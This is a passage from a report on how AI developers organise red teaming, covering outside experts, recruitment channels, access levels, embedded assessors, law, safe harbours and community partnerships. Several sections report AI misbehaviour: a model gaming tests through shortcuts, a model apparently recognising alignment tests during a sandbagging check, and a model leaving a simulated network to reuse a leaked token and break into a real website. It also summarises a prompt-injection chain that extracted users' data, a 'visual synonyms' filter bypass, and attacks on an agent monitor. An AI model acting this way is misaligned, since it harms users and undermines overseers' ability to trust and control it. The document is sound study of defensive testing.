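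The third dynamic, *organisational mediocracy* (the paper's spelling), is doing the minimum that regulators demand. An outside expert testing a government chatbot worked from an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An employee of an e-commerce company said the company wouldn't be the least compliant in AI safety but would aim to be "the second least". A company with that aim can check outputs against a list and doesn't need anyone who understands the harms the list leaves out.

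Few of the participants used research on actual users to decide what to test, though one company recruited particularly aggressive users to join its attacks. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect, participants gave vague answers. One said teenagers whose psychological state might suffer, another said people who believe others easily, and a third said only the customers of the company's platform. This vagueness makes it hard for a team to work out which experts it lacks.

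These interviews are evidence of how organisations can weaken red teaming, but they can't show how common this is. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience. The participants' average age was 26, and only two were women. All worked in China, which has its own rules on content, and five were university researchers.

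### Whether lack of independence explains the gap

People also attribute the gap to employees' lack of independence. Gillespie and colleagues note that even an internal red teamer with social or cultural expertise works for the company and may have conflicting incentives. One industry practitioner in *Going public* described a project on which the company sent them back to participants for "a different answer".

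This is a good reason to use outsiders as well, but it doesn't explain well why a company has so few experts on its staff. A company that mainly feared embarrassment would prefer employees, who are easier to control. Outsiders also face pressure. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the weather forecasting tester was an outsourced red teamer, as was another participant whose boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win.

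### Who ends up with the work

A company that doesn't hire people for their cultural knowledge may lean on employees who happen to have it. Colleagues may keep asking a Black engineer, for example, to check outputs for racism on top of the work that counts towards her promotion. Gillespie and colleagues raise the possibility that companies rely unfairly on minority employees in this way, but say it's unclear whether they do. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies treated AI ethics as a low-status chore and often gave it to women and other under-represented staff.

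Their own interviews describe how distressing work can shift to people with little power. At one e-commerce company, the red teamers who dealt with AI-generated pornography were at first mostly men. When men said that the material disturbed them, they moved to other work or left. Managers regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave them the job. The team felt uncomfortable when a male colleague presented such material but found it normal when a woman did, which made the arrangement look natural. Elsewhere, one red team consisted of four part-time interns, and on a government project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side.

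The account of the pornography work comes mainly from one of the two women in the study, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The women's case also differs from the Black engineer's. Managers gave the women this work because they expected them to stay, not because the women knew more about pornography. A company can therefore have women or minority employees on its red team without gaining any of the expertise it lacks.

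### The case for an in-house team

Companies still have reason to keep a red team of their own. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and that by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The team also built PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates part of the testing and can be reused across products. A series of short contracts would make it much harder to build up such tools and experience.

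A permanent team can also learn how a whole product fits together. In one operation, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts in languages with little training data to find out which internal functions a system used. They then hid instructions in material the system would read, which made it write a script to run those functions. Running the script let them extract users' private data. A tester who only typed questions into a chat window would probably have missed this, because the weakness was in the connections between the model and other software. Familiarity with a product has drawbacks, as the accounts of inertia show, but some faults are very hard to find without it.

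Secrecy is another reason to use employees. According to Ahmad and colleagues, intellectual property or legal problems may make an internal team the only practical choice. Testing can also produce dangerous information, such as a new way round a model's safeguards, and each additional person who knows it adds some risk. Half of the practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed worried about publicity. One recalled users who hunted for the worst thing a model could produce and posted it on social media instead of reporting it to the company. The public may benefit from such disclosures, but a company that expects them will share less with outsiders.

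Employees can also start earlier, examining a design before there is anything to show an outsider and while it is still easy to change. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development for this reason, and doing so would remove one cause of the resistance they describe. In principle outsiders could take part from the start, but then the company would have to share unfinished work with them for months.

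Job security lets employees spend a long time on a difficult problem and return to it at the next release, without having to find their next contract in the meantime. They may also find it easier to give a product manager bad news, although they could still worry about promotion.

Perhaps the strongest argument for in-house expertise is that insiders are better placed to get faults fixed. An outside expert usually delivers a report and leaves. At Microsoft, the red team finds the risks and the product teams have the resources to deal with them, so a tester can follow up on a finding and test the fix. In the study by Deng and colleagues, one researcher worked with engineers who were confident in their model and rarely talked to the research staff. The researcher got to speak to them directly after bringing in users' comments about the product. The comments interested the engineers, but someone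 inside the company had to present them.

These advantages depend on the company giving its red team early access and some authority, and many of the teams in the Chinese study had neither. They also come mostly from technical expertise. They justify keeping a permanent core of people who know the company's systems, but that knowledge wouldn't help them recognise a dangerous dose of gliclazide.

### What a company needs to know to buy expertise

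A company that buys in the other kinds of expertise can still find it hard to know what to ask for. One practitioner told Deng and colleagues that their team wanted real users to test its conversational products but didn't know who those users were, how much the products would affect them or how to reach them. Another team tried to list every relevant combination of identities but was overwhelmed by how many there seemed to be.

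Writing tasks for testers takes both an understanding of language models and training in research with human participants, so a company needs people with each skill who talk to each other. In most of the teams that discussed this, engineers with no such training wrote the tasks. One practitioner with a background in user research had only a "surface understanding" of language models and didn't feel able to write a good task alone.

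Someone also has to judge the results. In ordinary crowdsourced work, another practitioner explained, a company would throw out the answers of a person who always disagreed with everyone else. In a search for bias, that person may be the only one who has noticed the problem, so staff can't rely on a majority vote to tell an insight from a mistake. They can pay a second outside expert for an opinion, but they still have to decide whom to believe if the two disagree. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to get harder because judging the risks in more capable models' answers will require more knowledge.

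For the hypothetical developer with 40 areas to cover, two employees who could do all this would add $360,000 to the $720,000 it pays outsiders. The total of $1.08 million is 15% of what 40 specialists would cost. Without the two employees, the developer would spend a third less, but it would have nobody who could judge which findings from the outsiders' 4,800 hours of work to act on.

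## How outside experts are recruited and engaged

The hypothetical developer with 40 areas to cover could find experts by publishing an open call, phoning a professor someone on staff knows, hiring a testing firm, ordering testers from a data vendor, offering prizes, or letting an independent institute examine its model. These channels reach different people, largely because a different party selects the testers in each one.

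### Six recruitment channels

| Channel | Who selects the testers | Skills it reaches | Speed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing expert network | The developer, from applicants | Many fields, for a few hours each | Slow to set up, then quick | People who never hear of the call |
| One-off consultant | The developer, often through personal contacts | One field in depth | Quick, if staff know whom to ask | Experts outside the staff's own circles |
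| Specialist testing firm | The firm, once the client has chosen it | Attack techniques and security | Quick, because the firm has its own tools | Harms that take local or cultural knowledge to see |
| Data vendor or expert marketplace | The vendor, to the client's specification | Any language, degree or background the client can specify | Quick, even for large numbers | Problems outside the written task |
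| Bounty or contest | The testers themselves, by entering | Persistence and ingenuity | Weeks or months | Common faults too dull to win a prize |
| Independent evaluation body | The body, once the developer has granted access | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control | Weeks or months | Everyday harms such as stereotyping |

These are only tendencies, and a careful organiser can work against them. A consultant an employee already knows may be able to start next week, but a team of computer scientists is unlikely to know a diabetes nurse. An open call could reach one, though somebody has to read all the applications.

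Data vendors find large numbers of people quickly, but outsiders often can't learn who those people were. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of what AI developers disclose, records that OpenAI disclosed neither its main sources of new human-generated data nor the instructions it gave them. This finding concerns data for building models, not red teaming, but a company can disclose just as little about vendors it uses for testing.

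People choose for themselves whether to take part in bounties. Those who already hunt for security flaws know where to find them, but the nurse would have to hear of the bounty, realise that a question about Ramadan counted as an attack, and give up her evenings for the chance of a prize.

Independent evaluation bodies usually have the most say over method. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as outside partners. It had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

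*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes some outside experts who run their own tests and others who review the company's. OpenAI used reviewers when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to behave as dangerously as possible, because few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to repeat that experiment. The reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results and recommending changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. Reviewing takes fewer resources than repeating the work, but the reviewers depend on evidence that the company produced.

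OpenAI also asks experts to try a model on tasks from their own field. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it had biology specialists work through their own scenarios and score how much the model would help someone like them compared with a novice. Many other organisations would call this red teaming, but OpenAI keeps that term for attacks on particular safeguards.

### A campaign, step by step

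Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs a campaign with outside testers. Staff first choose which areas to test, based on early test results, past policy problems and the product's likely uses. They then write down starting hypotheses about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause the harm. For the health chatbot, one hypothesis might be that a patient with diabetes takes a dangerous dose after asking an innocent question. Another might be that a poisoner asks about lethal doses. Both concern medicines, but they call for different testers. Staff also decide whether an area needs human testers, since a reliable automated test may already cover it.

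Next, the organisers put the group together. Ahmad and colleagues consider professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages. The organisers then choose which version of the system to test, a consequential choice discussed separately below.

Testers also need instructions and an interface. The instructions describe the model, its existing safeguards, the priority areas for testing and how to record findings. OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for unknown risks, but if it already has a particular risk in mind, it may specify that risk and the format of the results.

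The interface can influence testers as much as the instructions do. A screen that resembles ChatGPT encourages people to explore, while one built for labelling data leads them through set tasks and produces tidier records. OpenAI has also used a screen that shows several answers side by side, which would have helped the nurse compare the answers to her ten prompts.

Once the reports come in, staff check the findings against existing policies, as in the nurse's case. Testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and the company makes the final decision. Some findings, such as a system working less well for one group of users, concern quality more than safety.

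Finally, the team turns findings into tests it can repeat. Outside testers of DALL·E 3 found gaps in its handling of misinformation, sexual content and self-harm, and GPT-4 expanded their prompts into a larger set. A language model rewrites a user's words as an image request before DALL·E 3 receives them, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model refused each bad prompt or rewrote it safely.

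Sometimes a finding leads to a new kind of test. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a standard way of encoding data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could decode.

Repeatable tests let a company get more out of an expensive campaign, which matters to smaller companies that can't afford many. But the tests mostly cover variations on what the testers thought of. For example, if nobody in the group had asked about fasting, GPT-4 would have had no fasting prompt to vary.

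### Four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions of a system that outsiders might test.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do early in development | It is hard to use and may not show its full abilities |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests, and what later training has added | It is less safe than the eventual product |
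| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether filters and similar protections work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the final product |
| After release | How the complete product behaves | The public is already using it |

Testing late gives a more accurate picture of the product but leaves less time to change it. Some faults can't appear until the safeguards are in place, because they are ways around those safeguards. Testers of the DALL·E systems, for example, got round a filter on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones.

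A model without safeguards that has not yet had its later training is often bad at following instructions. It can therefore seem less capable than it is, which can lead testers to underestimate what a criminal could do. For its biology specialists, OpenAI prepared a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, however harmful. The nurse needed to test the advice her patients would get from the finished chatbot, so the third level, just before release and with the safeguards on, would suit her best.

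These four levels date from 2024, when testers mostly typed a prompt and judged the answer. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator needs to know more than which version is being tested, because the result also depends on the "harness", the software that gives the model its tools and memory, and on how much computing the evaluator can afford. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the limit for one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A poorly funded evaluator could have concluded that the model was much less dangerous.

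Evaluators may also need to read the model's reasoning. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed those signs and found the result too reassuring.

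Deeper access also creates risks. OpenAI (2026) reported two accidents during outside tests of its models that July. In the first, UK AISI had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access so that models could attack a simulated network under realistic conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the simulation, reusing an access token that another company's agent had left in public and opening accounts with real internet services. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of detecting the activity. In the second, the security firm Irregular meant to isolate its tests from the internet but misconfigured them. Its fictional target happened to share a name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of such tests, including when evaluators may lower safeguards. Tighter rules would make accidents less likely but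 may make it harder for small outside groups to qualify.

### From the Red Teaming Network to embedded assessors

In 2023, OpenAI invited experts from around the world to join its Red Teaming Network. Until then, it had recruited outsiders from scratch before major releases. The network was meant to give it a standing group it could call on throughout a product's development, and members could discuss methods with each other between campaigns.

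OpenAI's call listed 26 fields, from chemistry and cybersecurity to anthropology, child safety and linguistics. OpenAI looked for people with demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field, enthusiasm for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also favoured people from varied backgrounds and under-represented groups, and people fluent in more than one language. Technical ability was optional. Members might work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI would pay them for their time on projects, and they would usually work under non-disclosure agreements.

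Such a short commitment suits a nurse with a full-time job. It is too short to learn a complex system well, so this kind of network is better at supplying domain expertise than technical expertise. Joining didn't guarantee work, because OpenAI picked members for each project and intended to bring new perspectives into later campaigns.

Applications to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI (2025) still called the network "extensive" in February 2025, and said it included research institutions and civil society organisations as well as individuals. In November 2025, OpenAI's account of outside testing mentioned structured red teaming and a Global Physician Network, but did not name the Red Teaming Network.

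OpenAI has since added other ways for outside experts to test its systems. In late 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for access to the company's next frontier models. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, which OpenAI described as ongoing work not tied to any one launch.

The largest change came in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version just before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the risks depend partly on how staff monitor it. An outsider who gets only the finished model can't examine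 that internal use or the monitoring.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same kind of access as employees. An open letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). OpenAI soon named four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

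On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week agreement for Transluce's staff to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

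Critics said this fell short of the offer. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not meet the original promise.

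The pilot does let outsiders see things that no member of the 2023 network was likely to see. An exercise earlier in the autumn suggests how useful such access can be. One employee of METR and one of the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reported that they found a number of new vulnerabilities.

But the embedded assessors do not replace the network. They come from four technically strong organisations and study whether models deceive people or escape control. Anthropologists, linguists and child safety specialists have no obvious place among them. The physician network covers medicine, though nurses might not qualify for it.

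### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic has let outsiders criticise its reasoning as well as its models. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR went on to review two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. Anthropic kept working with METR after they had disagreed in public, which is a good sign of METR's independence.

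For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. The companies decided which private information METR could publish. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a new model.

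Microsoft's best-documented red teaming is the work of its own staff, which leaves outsiders with less to go on.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Microsoft 18%.

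All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on open-ended red teaming, the search for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". None of the 12 described a process for finding such risks or clearly committed to using red-team findings in its models of how harm might happen. Google DeepMind covered the widest range of known dangers but used noncommittal phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Microsoft scored 7% for identifying risks, one of the three lowest results.

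These scores measure companies' promises, and their practice may be better or worse. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the practice had continued. Anthropic has also replaced the policy they assessed. Even so, the results are worrying, because a company that commits only to a fixed list of dangers has no formal reason to seek out unfamiliar experts who could add to it.

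### What the law requires

Outside evaluation has depended heavily on the goodwill of developers. In September 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were promising more outside evaluation, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get to test either company's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

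European law comes closest to requiring such testing. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", such as helping people to make biological weapons. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Under the version published in July 2025, signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early but can't find a suitable evaluator.

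California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to hire any. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also a weak deterrent for a company whose framework promises little.

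Both sets of rules concern catastrophes, so a developer could comply with either without ever asking a nurse about gliclazide or a Muslim patient about fasting.

### Testing without an invitation

People can also test a public chatbot without being recruited. A teacher might type racist prompts into a homework assistant to see whether it would repeat stereotypes to her pupils. This is red teaming, but it might break the company's terms of use. The company could close her account or, in principle, take legal action.

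Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that researchers may fear hurting their chances of a job at these companies. Companies give some people explicit permission through research access programmes, but they choose who gets in. Researchers without a famous institution behind them are the most likely to be put off.

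Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer a "safe harbour", a voluntary promise to protect good-faith research. It would have to protect testers from both legal action and losing their accounts, because a promise not to sue does little for a tester who can no longer log in.

Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law against people doing good-faith security research. That policy restrains prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. It was also written for security flaws, and a chatbot that demeans Muslims may not have one. IBM's policy (2025) has the same limit, because it defines good-faith research as the testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability".

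In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models behind most chatbots, offered outside testers comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It is meant to cover unintended behaviour as well as conventional security flaws, but it protects testers only if the company whose system they are testing has adopted it.

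Developers reasonably worry about going further, because an automated monitor can't distinguish a researcher who asks a chatbot for ricin instructions a hundred times from a poisoner who does the same. HackerOne's existing terms for security research exclude extortion, and under them researchers should ask first in borderline cases, but the monitor may close an account before anyone has looked into the tester's motives. A university could vouch for researchers in advance, but that would help academics, not the teacher. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would help her more, since she could explain what she was doing and get her account back.

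## How partnerships with affected communities are formed

A developer that pays ten Muslim patients with diabetes to test its health chatbot before Ramadan is recruiting testers. The developer chooses the topic and judges the answers, and the patients only look for bad ones. It would form a partnership if it worked with, for example, a patients' group at a large mosque, and the group helped decide what to test and what counts as harm. The group might worry less about gliclazide doses than about the chatbot repeatedly telling devout patients not to fast. Recruited testers could notice that too, but they would have no say in whether the developer treated it as a fault.

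### Four degrees of participation

Sherry Arnstein devised a widely used ladder of participation for public planning. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, as Groves and colleagues explain. Delgado and colleagues (2023) use four degrees of participation for AI projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*.

| Degree | What participants do | Example with the health chatbot |
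|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions on options that others have drawn up | Patients rate 50 answers about fasting |
| Inclusion | Discuss those options with the project team | Patients and staff debate which answers are unacceptable |
| Collaboration | Help to create the options | The patients' group and the developer write the test questions and the standard of harm together |
| Ownership | Run the process and decide the outcome | The group runs the test and decides whether the chatbot should answer questions about fasting at all |

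A partnership in the full sense starts at collaboration, because at the two lower degrees somebody else has already drawn up the options.

A project can rank at one level of participation by its form and at another by what is at stake. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's Red Teaming Network as an example. When outside experts discuss their findings with the project team, the form of the work counts as inclusion, but the stakes remain at the level of consultation because the developer alone decides what to do about the findings.

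Most participatory AI projects share little power with participants. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Eight projects let participants influence the model itself, for example its objective, and three involved community members from start to finish. None let participants conclude that AI was the wrong solution. The papers cover AI design in general, not red teaming. The researchers had set out to involve people, so ordinary product teams probably share even less power.

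Delgado and colleagues don't treat ownership as the right goal for every project. A patients' group may not want to run a safety test but could still insist on helping to write one.

### From choosing a community to reporting back

The developer first works out whom the system could harm. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that their team had chosen participants who were easy to reach, and that this had left out the people the project most wanted to benefit. Online notices can also leave people out. At a 2023 workshop of 53 researchers, advocates and community members, participants recalled older Black adults who missed information about Covid-19 vaccines because it appeared only on the internet. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) draws on the workshop discussions to list seven conditions for working together,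 including shared goals, clear roles and leadership by community members.

The developer then needs an organisation that the community trusts. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that Queer in AI held in 2022 on bias bounties, contests in which companies invite the public to find bias in their systems. One team suggested that local youth centres look after the data, with technology companies providing tools but not governance. Small organisations often lack the staff for this, so the developer may end up with whichever organisation has time. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes one way to reduce the organisations' workload. Five civil-society organisations gave a broad view of what people needed from health chatbots, and individual community members supplied the detail. The project, which also involved fifteen data workers,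 collected questions and evaluated the chatbots' answers.

Next, the two sides agree on what the work is for, which is hard if they define the problem differently. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared 91 research papers with 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports. The research papers concentrated on detecting bias, traced it to datasets and recommended technical reforms. The public texts blamed historical and systemic discrimination. Twenty-eight texts can't establish what Black Americans want from AI developers, but the comparison suggests that a partnership could go wrong at the start. For example, a developer may plan to count stereotypes when the community wants to discuss whether employers should use the system to screen job applicants at all.

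Training comes before the design work because people who don't know what a model can do will struggle to say how to test it. One participant at the Greenwood event in Tulsa told Singh and colleagues that they thought most people in the room were beginners and that the session gave them too much at once.

The partners can now write the tests and decide what counts as harm together, but often the organisers have made these choices before the community arrives. Some of the people who later organised the Queer in AI workshop took part in Twitter's 2021 bias bounty for its photo-cropping algorithm, and were disappointed that the scoring rubric missed common harms to queer people.

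During testing, the partner has to protect participants as well as find faults. Teams at the workshop pointed out that people may reveal that they are gay by reporting a harm they have suffered, and one team asked for anonymous reporting. A developer that wants detailed personal accounts may find anonymity inconvenient, so the partners should agree on whether reports will be anonymous before anyone submits one.

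Developers can easily neglect to report back once they have their results. A red teamer whom Singh and colleagues call David heard that the developer might use his group's prompts to update its safety filters, and the content policy also seemed open to change, but he never learned whether either had changed. A community organisation in his position would be unable to tell the members it had persuaded to take part whether their work had made a difference.

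Finally, both sides decide whether to continue, which often depends on money. One academic told Delgado and colleagues about planning a multi-year project in the hope of finding outside funding later. If the funding doesn't come, the community loses the relationship just as it has learned how to use it. The community also needs a way to stop the project or seek redress if the work does harm. Otherwise it can only put up with the arrangement or leave.

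### Who set the agenda in six projects

The six projects below all invited outsiders to judge AI systems, but they gave those outsiders very different things to decide.

| Project | Who started it | Who took part | What participants could decide | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, with industry and government | More than 2,000 volunteers, including community-college students | How to attack the models | An open dataset and, later, a bug bounty |
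| Greenwood event, Tulsa | SeedAI and Black Tech Street, a local organisation | People interested in AI, many of them beginners | How to attack and use the models | Mainly education |
| US pilot, 2024 | Humane Intelligence and the standards agency NIST | 457 US residents | How to attack the models | Test results, and a second event for the top scorers |
| Bias-bounty workshop, 2022 | Queer in AI | Nine teams at an academic conference | What to criticise and what to propose | Proposals that no company has to adopt |
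| Singapore challenge, 2024 | A government agency and Humane Intelligence | More than 350 people from nine countries | How to bring out stereotypes | Data for new benchmarks |
| Rubric study, 2026 | Researchers, some from the communities concerned | 27 people from three communities | What makes a picture appropriate | Six rubrics for scoring image generators |

SeedAI helped organise the DEF CON and Greenwood events. One supporter of inviting community-college students told Singh and colleagues that each college has its own local industries and problems. Its students might include loggers who also work as metalworkers and live on an eroding coast, and they would try uses that a developer hadn't considered. But at DEF CON, the students had to work within the organisers' 21 categories of harm. The Greenwood event mixed attacks with practical tasks, such as asking a model to plan the launch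 of a business. Participants there probably had more freedom to explore local concerns, but the event was as much about teaching them to use AI as about testing it.

In the US pilot, NIST defined the scenarios in advance. Participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. They could complete these tasks without raising a harm that worried them more. The 30 highest scorers then formed the pool for an event at a security conference, where testers attacked office software and also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming. This gave them some influence over the risk categories, but they qualified through their skill as attackers, and no community had chosen them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, which the organisers wrote, argues that such exercises help civil society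 keep its "agenda-setting power", but the pilot's scenarios only weakly support that claim.

Institutions in several countries shared decisions in the Singapore challenge. IMDA, the government agency that ran it, reasoned that no single party could test so many languages and cultures. Partner institutes developed the method, and participants tested four models, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). A news story on Magzter reported that the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages. In the next round, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked data. An attack in Malay might get past safeguards that work in English, but recognising a leaked password takes much less cultural expertise than recognising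 a stereotype.

Participants in the Queer in AI workshop had the most freedom to change the question they were asked. The organisers expected suggestions for fairer scoring rubrics, but teams also asked who should own a bounty, why a company would run one honestly and whether some systems should exist at all. They envisioned a coalition of researchers and affected communities in which the communities could veto a system. Dennler and colleagues conclude that bias bounties can work only if communities own them. Five of the nine teams raised concerns about control, but only two directly discussed ownership and incentives, so the workshop is better evidence that participants were dissatisfied than that they agreed on community ownership.

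In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) gave participants a narrower question and more influence over the answer. They worked with blind and partially sighted people in the UK and with current and former residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at pictures of objects from their own culture and said which pictures were fit to show the public, and why. The researchers turned these reasons into yes-or-no criteria. For example, a guide cane must have white sections and must not look like a wooden walking stick, which participants associated with sighted people.

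For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write its own rubrics. Its rubric for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. When the researchers applied the communities' rubrics to 300 new pictures from five image generators, 40% of the guide cane pictures passed, but none of the 50 pictures of the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, did. Of the six projects, this one came closest to letting participants define failure, although the researchers chose the objects and made the final decisions on the criteria.

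### Work in Africa and India

Red teaming that a community starts and controls seems to be rare, and the clearest examples of community leadership come from related work. *The urban right to AI* (2026) cites a 2020 project on machine translation for African languages, in which language communities collected and annotated data alongside researchers and linguists. Their work led to new datasets and benchmarks. A community that can build a benchmark already has much of what it needs to test a chatbot, but it would still need access to the developer.

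*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers red teaming in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Testing in these languages could reveal faults that English prompts might miss. However, researchers can test a model in Yoruba without giving Yoruba speakers a say in the aims of the work.

The two Indian groups in the rubric study had a facilitator from their own state, who could recognise things an outsider would have had to ask about. But the workshops were in English, which must have excluded many people who speak only Malayalam or Tamil, some of whom may know more about snake boats than the participants.

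### Who may speak for a community

In the rubric study, participants from the same community disagreed about the appropriateness of 33% of the workshop images. For example, blind and partially sighted participants were divided over a guide cane with red reflective tape. Johnson and colleagues left contested criteria out of the rubrics. The rubrics matched the majority's judgment on more than 80% of the images, but the researchers had used those same judgments to write the rubrics.

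Leaving out a disputed criterion is simple, but it removes the minority's view from every later score. In Britain, red bands on a white cane usually mean that the user is deaf as well as blind, so the question of red markings may matter a great deal to a few people. Anthropic made a similar choice when it asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for its chatbot, keeping those with broad support and dropping controversial ones, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first. A developer could instead keep the disputed criteria and report them separately, so that readers can see where the community is divided.

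An intermediary may also have its own interests. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about an algorithm that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help screen reports about families. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. The outside stakeholders named in one evaluation included caseworkers, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not parents.

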